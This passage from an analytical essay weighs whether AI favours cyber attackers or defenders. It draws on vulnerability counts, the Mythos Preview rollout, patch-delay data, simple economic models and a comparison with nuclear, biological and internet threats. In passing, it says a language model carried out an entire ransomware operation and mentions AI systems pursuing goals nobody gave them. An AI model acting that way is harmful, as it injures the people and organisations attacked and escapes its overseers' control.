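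Finally, in the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it, though many flaws remain on people's machines long after that. If defenders find all ten flaws but fix only five, the attacker can still use the other five.

### The surge in recorded flaws

The CVE catalog gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), new entries rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November. By December 5 the year's total was about 109,000, compared with 48,000 for all of 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a midyear forecast of about 66,000, which the count passed in September.

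Changes in reporting can cause part of any such increase. For example, the Linux project began assigning its own identifiers in 2024 and soon added thousands of bug fixes to the catalog. But the number of flaws rated high or critical also rose about fourfold, from 2,035 in January 2026 to 7,995 in November, so trivial reports alone don't explain the increase.

Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI-assisted search (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws, or about 0.5 percent, so most of the searching must be happening elsewhere.

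Attackers have exploited only a small fraction of these flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, divided the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly identified as exploited by the number of flaws recorded in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in earlier years. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, so AI-found flaws don't seem unusually likely to be exploited.

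VulnCheck still put the share of catalogued flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4 percent in November, but the catalog is growing, so a steady share means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The catalog gained about 71,000 entries from July to November, so if the ratio held, attackers exploited about 1,000 more in those five months. Google's researchers track fewer cases but also see an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

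Most exploited flaws aren't zero-days, though, and the model predicts only zero-days. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* reports that Google counted 100 zero-days used by attackers in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Over those years, the number of flaws recorded each year rose by more than two-thirds. VulnCheck's data for early 2026 look similar. In 23 percent of cases, attackers used the flaw on or before the day it was published, down from 29 percent in 2025. The number of such flaws was about 116 in six months, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025.

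These counts omit attacks that nobody has detected yet, and Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often arrives long after publication. But so far they don't show the jump in zero-days one would expect if AI had mainly helped attackers find secret flaws. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using flaws that are already public. They think AI may help attackers compare a program before and after a fix to work out what the fix repaired. If so, a defender's discovery can help attackers break into machines whose owners haven't installed the update.

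None of this shows what share of all flaws defenders have found. If they were close to finding them all, new reports should become rarer even as people search harder. Across all software, reports haven't become rarer. The count barely grew between October and November, but Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that a dip in published flaws often means only that the people who process them were on vacation or sick.

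Google expects software to go through both halves of the curve, favoring attackers first and defenders later. deSouza (2026), who runs the company's security products business, predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk."

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

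In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits to help them secure their software. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found much stronger support for the claim about exploiting flaws than for the claim about finding them.

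Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 major software organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples. AISLE's argument is only partly convincing, because recognizing a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

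In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools had already found what Mythos Preview could find. If so, this kind of tool may have few flaws left to find in curl. But curl's lead developer was getting many good reports from other people that spring, so the software still had flaws to find.

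Epoch AI thinks the AI model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That matters to defenders, who have to check every report. The AI model's improvement at exploiting flaws is more worrying, because an attacker who gets better at exploitation can do more damage with the same number of flaws. The zero-day model leaves out exploitation because that model ends when the attacker learns of a flaw. Better exploitation also helps defenders, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but they can fix a flaw without one.

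Restricting the AI model to defenders gave them a head start. In the mathematical model with ten flaws, if defenders have already found five when each side spends 2 units, the attacker can expect only 0.6 zero-days instead of 1.6. This advantage is temporary. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed it was no longer possible to keep such AI abilities from malicious actors.

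### When the best scan costs too much to run everywhere

AI could also favor attackers because the best models are expensive to run. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) says that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, partly because most automated security tools needed little computing power. The most capable models need much more, especially when they work on a problem for a long time. If this continues, defenders may be unable to afford the best tools for their whole attack surface, while attackers can afford them for a few targets. Attackers already have this advantage with skilled human hackers, whose time is expensive.

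Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and a thorough AI scan costs $1,000 per system. Scanning all of them would cost the company $1 million, while an attacker can scan 100 of them for $100,000. If each system has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one.

Suppose the company can afford to scan only 900 systems and fixes what it finds. If the attacker doesn't know which 100 were skipped and picks 100 at random, only about ten of them will be unscanned, and the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10 percent. If the attacker can tell which systems were skipped, the chance is still 63 percent. High running costs therefore hurt defenders most when attackers can identify the unscanned systems, for instance because they are visibly old.

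At the 13-fold annual decline in AI prices that Roodman and Bye measured on other tasks, the $1 million scan would cost about $77,000 a year later. But Withers is concerned with the best models available at any time, and an attacker could buy a newer one by then. The lower price answers Withers's concern only if the newer model finds few serious flaws that last year's missed. The curl result is mildly encouraging on this point, but it comes from one unusually well-checked program.

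Defenders can also share the work of finding and fixing flaws. Lohn lists defenders' greater numbers among the arguments for a defensive advantage, though he also lists attackers' ability to choose their targets among the arguments for an offensive one. If many companies use the same program, one scan and one fix can protect them all. This doesn't help much with software that a company wrote for itself, or with mistakes in how it set up its network.

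Garrity reads the exploitation data more optimistically. He thinks giving defenders access to the best models is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His data cover a period when access to the most capable models was limited, so we can't tell from them what happens once attackers have those models too.

### Defenses that wear out and attackers who give up

Fixing a flaw removes it permanently, but other defenses can lose their value as attackers adapt. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a contest success function. The chance of a breach is

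q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, d is the defender's investment in AI, and s measures how effective that investment is. The attacker's investment in AI raises h, the strength of the attack, and lowers δ, the share of the defender's effectiveness that remains.

If q₀ is 50 percent, h is 1 and δds is 4, the chance of a breach is 17 percent. It rises to 29 percent if the attacker doubles h, and to 40 percent if the attacker also halves δ. The more the defender invests, the more the attacker can gain by undermining that investment, so defensive investment can also encourage the attacker to invest more.

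This model can produce the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Suppose both sides invest the same amount x, q₀ is 50 percent, s is 2, h = √(1 + x) and δ = 1/(1 + x). The chance of a breach falls from 50 percent to 41 percent when x is 1, then rises to 52 percent when x is 8 and 63 percent when x is 24. These values are invented, and x measures how intensively each side uses AI, not what it spends. The example shows that more investment doesn't have to favor defenders eventually if attackers can keep finding ways around a defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is better suited to finding and fixing flaws in code, while Bono's is better suited to software that tries to detect intruders.

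Bono also considers a defender with many systems. Suppose the defender spreads the investment from the first example evenly over ten systems. If what it learns from an attack on one system helps it protect only that system, δds falls to 0.4 and each system's chance of a breach rises from 17 percent to 42 percent. If it can use what it learns to detect attacks on all the others, the chance stays at 17 percent per system, however many systems there are.

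This suggests another answer to Withers, because sharing information can make up for a large attack surface. But companies may share too little, since much of the benefit goes to others. They may also spend too much on private defenses that only send the attacker to a different victim. Bono bases this last point on general economic reasoning, not on the model.

Majumdar and Chavan examine AI systems, such as assistants that read documents and act on them. A new wording or a longer conversation can create a new attack, so the attack surface may keep growing without limit. They prove that if it does, a defender can eventually block each attack and still always have some attack left to block, so saturation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's sense may never come.

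But defenders don't need saturation if they can make attacks unprofitable. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender first decides how much to invest in finding weaknesses and repairing damage after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. In the zero-day model, if a zero-day is worth $100,000 to an attacker and a unit of effort costs $30,000, searching stops being profitable once the defender has found seven of the ten flaws, because each unit then yields only 0.3 zero-days, worth $30,000. An attacker who values a zero-day at $1 million, such as a government, would keep searching until the defender had found 97 percent of the flaws.

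## Whether defenses reach those who need them

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, writes a fix and installs the fix on the affected machines. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. The fix cost almost nothing to copy, but many organizations still hadn't installed it 59 days later, when a worm called WannaCry spread through the flaw to computers around the world. The worm disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

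Speed and coordination need a criterion of their own. A simple measure is

protected share = coverage × effectiveness

Coverage is the share of those at risk who have the defense in place when the attack comes, and effectiveness is the share of attacks it then stops. If coverage is 32 percent, improving effectiveness from 90 to 99 percent raises the protected share only from 29 to 32 percent. Doubling coverage instead would raise the protected share to 58 percent. These figures overstate protection if attackers can tell who is unprotected.

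### Weakest-link and best-shot protection

The damage from a gap in coverage depends on how people's efforts combine. Economists used to assume that individual contributions to a shared good add up. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other cases. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how well everyone is protected, while under the best-shot rule the largest contribution does.

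Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. If attackers can choose where to climb, the city's defense depends on the lowest point of its wall. It depends only on the highest wall when the city has several, one behind another.

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link task, because one country where the disease still spread could reinfect the others. Designing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot task, because one good design can serve the world, although delivering the doses takes much longer. Defending against the WannaCry worm had elements of both. One unpatched computer could let the worm into a hospital's network, but a single researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it worldwide by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

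Weakest-link risk grows quickly with the number of parties. Suppose that n organizations share a network, that each has a chance p of missing an important update, and that one miss lets an attacker reach all of them. Then

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Organizations | Chance of a breach if each has a 2% chance of missing the update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

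Each of the 100 organizations would have to cut its own chance of a miss a hundredfold, to about 0.02 percent, to bring their combined risk back down to 2 percent. Defenders benefit from the same formula when the task is best-shot. If 100 teams each have a 2 percent chance of finding a countermeasure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. Both calculations assume that the parties succeed or fail independently.

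Hirshleifer found that, compared with cases where contributions add up, people underprovide a shared good less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. Someone who contributes too little under the weakest-link rule may reduce their own protection too, while under the best-shot rule they can wait for someone else to succeed.

But some organizations may find protection too expensive. In Varian's model, the organization with the lowest benefit relative to its costs sets the level of reliability for everyone. Suppose ten organizations share a system that is worth 1 to each of them if it holds. The chance that it holds is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the smallest effort anyone makes. Nine organizations pay 0.01 per unit of effort and the tenth pays 0.2. The tenth stops when reliability reaches 80 percent, and the others gain nothing by going further. The best level for the group as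 a whole is 97 percent. The nine would gain more from the tenth's extra effort than that effort costs, so it would make sense for them to pay for it.

The weakest-link rule only partly describes most computer security. A shop that doesn't install software updates mainly endangers itself and its customers, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of such shops. The rule fits better where companies share a network or a supplier.

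### Why defenders can't use AI as freely

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers can use AI more easily than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he started from a maxim he credited to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems while defenders face "political" ones.

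Chismon's argument has three steps:

1. An attacker gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Automated tools do well on tasks like this. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defense worked or that nobody attacked.
2. A failed attack usually costs the attacker little, but a failed defensive action can break the system it was meant to protect. A patch might take down the connection that employees use to work from home, or a new firewall rule might block a business function.
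3. Because mistakes are costly and success is hard to measure, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. That limits how fast defenders can automate.

This argument is most convincing for people who run live systems. Developers who repair code before releasing it can tell much more easily whether the repair worked, because an exploit that succeeded before it should fail afterward. The NCSC also sees large potential gains for defense. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a post written with the NCSC, lists making systems harder to attack and detecting threats among the uses of AI. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. Chismon says that defenders can't yet rely on such agents and should keep improving security in the traditional way. He recommends starting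 with low-risk jobs such as summarizing threat reports.

Martin notes that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed the predicted surge in cyberattacks or any rise comparable to that in patches. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share may be higher, because investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. This evidence doesn't refute Chismon's claim, which is about where AI is heading, but it does count against the view that AI has already overwhelmed defenders.

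### How long fixes take to arrive

The ratings company Moody's found that organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Attackers can be much faster, exploiting high-severity flaws within three days on average, according to Rapid7.

If organizations install a fix at a steady rate and half of them have it after 87 days, then

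share still exposed after t days = 2^(−t/87)

If organizations install a fix at a steady rate and half have done so after 87 days, 98 percent are still exposed after three days and 79 percent after 30 days. Cutting the exposed share to 10 percent by the third day would require half of all organizations to install the fix within about 22 hours. Real organizations don't patch at a steady rate, and many hurry when they hear of attacks, but they could not plausibly hurry enough to cut the time from 87 days to 22 hours.

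Attackers appear slower in other data. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) examines 1,656 flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and 47 percent of the flaws took more than a year. Only 23 percent were confirmed within a week, whereas Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

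The two results probably measure different things. Heaton uses the date CISA listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. CISA also started its list only in 2021 and included many older flaws.

Taken at face value, Heaton's dates imply that an organization that installed every update within 30 days would have patched about 70 percent of these flaws before attackers exploited them. If Rapid7's figure is more accurate, monthly updates would come too late to stop the first attacks on most of the flaws, though they would still protect against later ones.

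### Flaws found and flaws fixed

It can also take a long time before there is any fix to install. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In early November 2026, it listed 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 and had been told about another 4,866 but not fixed them. Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193.

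By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this figure with Anthropic's own dashboard and found a higher one there. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 percent. Its count is higher because it includes every fix maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that found these flaws, so neither is neutral. By either count, the large majority of reported flaws had no known fix.

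The backlog of unfixed flaws has grown since the spring. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures that Coopersmith passed on to other security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
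| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. Some of the gap is due to timing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger after September 8, so maintainers had less than two months to deal with them.

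Anthropic says the main constraint on fixing software flaws is people's capacity to check and report them, then to design and deploy patches. By October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

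Anthropic has since offered maintainers a tool that lets them request scans and check the results themselves. This gets findings to them sooner but gives them more of the work. Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analyzed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity.

Verifying flaws before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that does this for every flaw, and he says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. Control over the code probably helps even more, because a company repairing its own systems doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two totals aren't directly comparable,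 because an internal issue may be much easier to fix than a flaw in a program that millions of people use.

### Organizations that update late

Even when a fix exists, some organizations are consistently slow to install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations," which depend on old software and have too few security staff. A British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32 percent figure may understate how many businesses update promptly, since a small firm whose computers update automatically may have no written policy.

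Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect could be a reasonable bet when attacks required scarce human labor. An attack is worthwhile if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose a criminal has a 10 percent chance of extorting $20,000 from a small firm, for an expected gain of $2,000. If the attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labor, the criminal will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the firm becomes a target even though its defenses have not changed. The firm also has too little reason to prepare, because its customers bear part of the harm when their data leaks.

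In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain an advantage later only if they invest more as attackers do, but an organization that lags behind others may not do so until after an attack. Murphy and Stone expected attacks to increase dramatically in the near future. Their account of the incentives is persuasive, but their forecast looks too early so far.

### Slayton's case for skill and organization

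Rebecca Slayton argues that technology alone doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) compares each side's benefits minus its costs, instead of costs alone. Costs depend on how complex each side's goals are and how well its organization manages complicated technology. The defender usually has the more complex job, but good management can offset much of that disadvantage. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defense to poor management.

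Her main evidence is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, summarizes her estimates:

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost to the attackers | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Cost to the defender | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Value that each side placed on Iran's nuclear program | About $10 billion a year |

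The attackers paid roughly ten times as much as the defender. They had to break into computers and, harder still, learn how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges. That knowledge is largely tacit, and getting it required spies on the ground. Slayton judges the attack relatively ineffective because it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months.

The attack could still have been worthwhile. At $10 billion a year, three months of the program is worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the attack cost. A delay may be worth much less than that, but the comparison shows why Slayton includes benefits as well as costs.

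Slayton describes her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and others disagree about Stuxnet's cost. Cluley's *Stuxnet* discusses a Dutch media report that put it at $1 billion. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analysis estimating that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, so an attacker who didn't care about secrecy could have paid less than half as much. Halving Slayton's figure for the attackers' cost would still leave them paying about five times as much as the defender.

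Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since its target was a hardened plant with no outside network connection. Slayton replies that she chose it for its influence, and that scholars had used it to argue both that attack is easy and that it is hard. Stuxnet is a good counterexample to the claim that cyberattack is always cheaper than defense, but it doesn't generalize well to criminals who lock a small firm's files, since they don't have to understand centrifuges and don't mind being noticed.

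Slayton also found that skilled labor accounted for most of the cost on both sides. If AI makes that labor cheaper, the side that can use AI sooner will benefit more, and Chismon expects attackers to be first.

### When nobody has to remember to update

Some defenses reach people without any decision on their part. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei measured how quickly people moved to new browser versions. Three weeks after a release, 97 percent of active Chrome users had the latest version, compared with 24 percent of Opera users. Chrome updated itself silently, while Opera users had to download and install the new version themselves. Any other differences between the two groups were probably too small to explain the gap.

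Changing a default can work too. Google said in 2022 that it had switched on two-step verification for more than 150 million accounts, and that break-ins among those users had fallen by half.

A central provider can also fix a flaw before it reaches anyone. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers repaired it before release, so users did not have to do anything. Apple's customers benefit from Apple's spending on security without having to match it. According to devtake, version 150 of the Firefox browser included fixes for 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and Firefox normally updates itself. Anthropic says that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Unlike most people who report flaws to volunteers, these companies control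 both the code and the delivery of fixes.

When one provider protects everyone, a weakest-link problem becomes closer to a best-shot one. In the earlier example, 100 organizations that each have a 2 percent chance of missing an update face an 87 percent chance of a breach. If one provider updates all of them and has the same 2 percent chance of failure, the risk falls to 2 percent, but if the provider fails, all 100 miss the update. An average of two organizations miss the update in both cases, so the provider helps most when one gap endangers everybody or when it is more reliable than its customers. A provider's own mistake can also spread widely, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

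Automatic updates are also harder to use on some systems than on others. In its guidance, the NCSC judges an automated action by its reach and impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is, and whether someone can reverse it. A browser update does well on most of these criteria, since a user can usually restart the program or install an older version. A hospital can't take the same risk with a machine that is keeping a patient alive. Outside providers also can't easily update software that a company wrote for itself.

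For organizations that must install their own updates, Varian's analysis supports a legal standard of care. Making one party pay for all losses doesn't work well in a weakest-link system, because those who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves, and their neglect is enough to cause a breach. Under a negligence rule, an organization pays only if its precautions fell below the standard. A court could, for example, expect businesses to install serious security updates within two weeks. That would be much faster than 87 days, but still too slow for flaws that attackers exploit within three days.

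## The criteria applied side by side to nuclear, biological, cyber, internet and AI technologies

The fullest earlier comparison of this kind is Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published by the Belfer Center in 2017. Hoping to learn how governments should handle AI, they compared nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, all of which had changed warfare. They used five dimensions: destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual-use potential, and how hard it is to monitor what others are doing with the technology.

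Nuclear weapons are the most destructive of the four, but they are expensive, complicated and comparatively easy to monitor. Aircraft are also expensive and complicated, but civilian and military engineers need many of the same parts and skills. Britain sold Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and Soviet engineers copied them for the fighters that later fought Western pilots over Korea. Cyberattacks usually destroy less, range from cheap and simple to expensive and complicated, and are hard for outsiders to monitor. Biotechnology could be as deadly as nuclear weapons, but it keeps getting cheaper and simpler, and thousands of ordinary laboratories depend on it.

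Allen and Chan thought AI could be a worst case because it might be very destructive, cheap and simple to apply once developed, useful to almost every business, and hard to monitor.

Some of their judgments on AI are out of date. They described convincing forgeries of voices and video as a future development, but listeners now mistake most cloned voices for the real speaker. They also expected software to take over much of the skilled labor in advanced hacking, and a language model has since carried out an entire ransomware operation. Cheap long-range strike weapons have arrived too, though the early Shahed drones relied on satellite navigation rather than AI.

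The single dimension for cost is the most outdated of Allen and Chan's five. Training a leading model costs more every year, while running a model of a given ability costs far less every year, so AI could be rated either cheap or expensive. Training is also easier to monitor than use. A company can hardly hide the data centers it needs to train a leading model, but nobody can watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. Allen and Chan discuss the offense-defense balance separately from the five dimensions, which describe a technology mostly from the attacker's side.

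### Five technologies and seven criteria

A cost ratio means little unless the attacker's and defender's objectives are specified, so each row below is for one use of a technology. "Internet" covers the misuse of services that work as designed, such as email, and "cyber" covers break-ins.

| Technology and use | Cost ratio favors | Cost of entry | Cost of replication | Scale of output | Defender's burden | More investment by both sides favors | Speed of defenses |
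|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: missiles fired at cities | Attackers | Very high | High | Enormous per event | Every city at once | Attackers | No working shield to deliver |
| Biological: a new contagious pathogen | Attackers | High, but disputed | Almost nothing after release | Possibly enormous | Everyone, or all vital workers | Depends what defenders buy | Months for vaccines, days for stored respirators |
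| Cyber: break-ins through software flaws | Depends on the target | Low for simple attacks, high for advanced ones | Almost nothing until detection | Usually small, sometimes worldwide | Every exposed machine | Attackers first, perhaps defenders later | Hours to months |
| Internet: bulk fraud and spam | Attackers, except at chokepoints | Very low | Almost nothing per message, more per victim | Small per event, large in total | Light at banks and filters, heavy elsewhere | Defenders, weakly | Fast at central services |
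| AI: models that help an attacker | Depends on the use | Very high to train, low to download | Low and falling | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Unclear | Fast for software, slow for people |

The nuclear cost ratio would reverse for a strike meant to disarm the enemy. The cost of entry is very high partly because governments have controlled the technology. At a 2016 panel, published that year as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Benefits and Risks of Nuclear, Biological, and Information Technologies*, the nuclear policy expert James Acton gave three reasons they have been able to do so. Inspectors need to track only a few materials, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and these don't multiply as microbes do. Governments are involved in everything nuclear. And the technology has spread surprisingly little, so export controls still work.

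Acton was describing the legally binding rules, backed by inspections, that stop more states from getting the bomb. The arrangements for keeping nuclear material away from terrorists are a patchwork, and most have no legal force or means of verification, so the barrier is least certain against someone who steals the material.

Biology's cost of entry is the most disputed cell in the table. Tucker (2010), in *Double-Edged Innovations*, argues that getting biological weapons poses fewer technical hurdles and is less likely to be discovered than building an improvised nuclear device. Pathogens exist in nature, reproduce, have many legitimate uses and emit nothing detectable from a distance, while fissile material is the opposite in each respect. Montague would answer that making an agent spread is much harder than getting one. Both can be right, because Tucker is discussing biological weapons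 in general and the table is about a new pandemic. Tucker also thought terrorists were unlikely to use advanced biology, because most lack the money and skill and prefer weapons they know.

Whether more investment helps the defender in biology depends on what the money buys. Research on countermeasures can give more people access to dangerous pathogens, while stockpiling respirators does not. Elisa Harris, a biological weapons expert on the same panel as Acton, described how the United States tightened access to these pathogens after the 2001 anthrax letters while greatly increasing research on countermeasures. The National Institutes of Health awarded 33 grants for work on potential biological warfare agents from 1996 to 2000 and almost 500 over the next four years. High-containment laboratories increased from about 400 to an estimated 1,500, and by 2014 some 11,000 people were approved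 to work with the most tightly controlled agents. Harris thinks this growth undercut the effort to restrict access. The FBI's conclusion that a biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters is a reason to take her view seriously.

In cyber conflict, no single cost ratio describes both Stuxnet and a criminal using a cheap tool to attack a small firm. More investment should eventually favor defenders if flaws run out and users install the fixes, but neither condition is certain to hold.

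For bulk fraud, the cost ratio favors attackers if victims have to deal with every message, and defenders if banks refuse the payments. More investment helps defenders slightly, because additional fraudsters mostly compete for the same victims.

Most entries in the AI row depend on how the AI is used. The row leaves out harm that an AI system might do while pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Such harm would have no attacker, so there would be no attacker's costs to compare with the defender's.

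### Why the ranking reverses from one column to the next

Nuclear missiles have about the worst cost ratio in the table, because stopping them costs several times as much as building them, but they are the least worrying technology by cost of entry, since only nine states have them. Internet fraud is the reverse, because almost anybody can attempt it and almost no single attempt does serious damage.

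These results don't conflict, because the cost ratio applies to attackers who already have the weapon, and the cost of entry limits how many of them there are. A very bad ratio therefore does little harm if nobody can exploit it, while defenders can still be in danger despite a good ratio if they face a million attackers.

The number of attackers also changes which defenses work. The nine governments with nuclear weapons are easy to locate and each has a country to lose, so the threat of retaliation can prevent attacks that interceptors can't stop. Retaliation is much less useful against large numbers of anonymous attackers. But when attacks come every day, defenders get constant practice, and they can tolerate a filter that sometimes fails. A defense against nuclear missiles would have to work the first time, and nobody can practice against a real attack.

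A strong country may not want a weapon that is cheap to acquire. Allen and Chan say that the United States went from aggressively developing biological weapons to giving them up because they were becoming cheaper and simpler. A country with a large nuclear arsenal gained little from a second way to destroy cities, and had a lot to lose if its own research made biological weapons affordable to poorer enemies. Allen and Chan conclude that the United States has an interest in influencing the cost and complexity of military technologies, as well as in being good at them.

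Pathogens and malware can both replicate, so biology and cyber look similar in the attacker's columns. They differ in the defender's columns, because defenders can copy a software fix but have to manufacture every dose of a vaccine.

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst

A single ranking requires combining the columns, and the method used can affect which technology comes first. The scores below are rough guesses on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst for defenders.

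| | Nuclear missiles | Internet fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | 8 | 6 |
| Ease of entry | 1 | 9 |
| Ease of replication | 2 | 9 |
| Harm per event | 10 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 21 | 25 |
| **Product** | 160 | 486 |
| **Worst single score** | 10 | 9 |

Internet fraud is the more dangerous technology if one adds or multiplies the scores, and nuclear missiles are if one takes the worst.

Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but being easy to copy doesn't make a harmless thing dangerous. The ranking also depends on how the criteria are weighted. Counting harm per event twice raises the nuclear total to 31 and the fraud total to only 26, which reverses their order.

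Multiplying the scores avoids the first problem, because a very low score on any criterion pulls the product down. Corsi and colleagues give a reason to combine factors in roughly this way. They call access to an AI system a critical "bottleneck," because tight control over who can use a system limits what anyone can do with it, for attack or defense, however capable or adaptable it is. They say that strong safeguards can similarly neutralize threats from a highly capable system.

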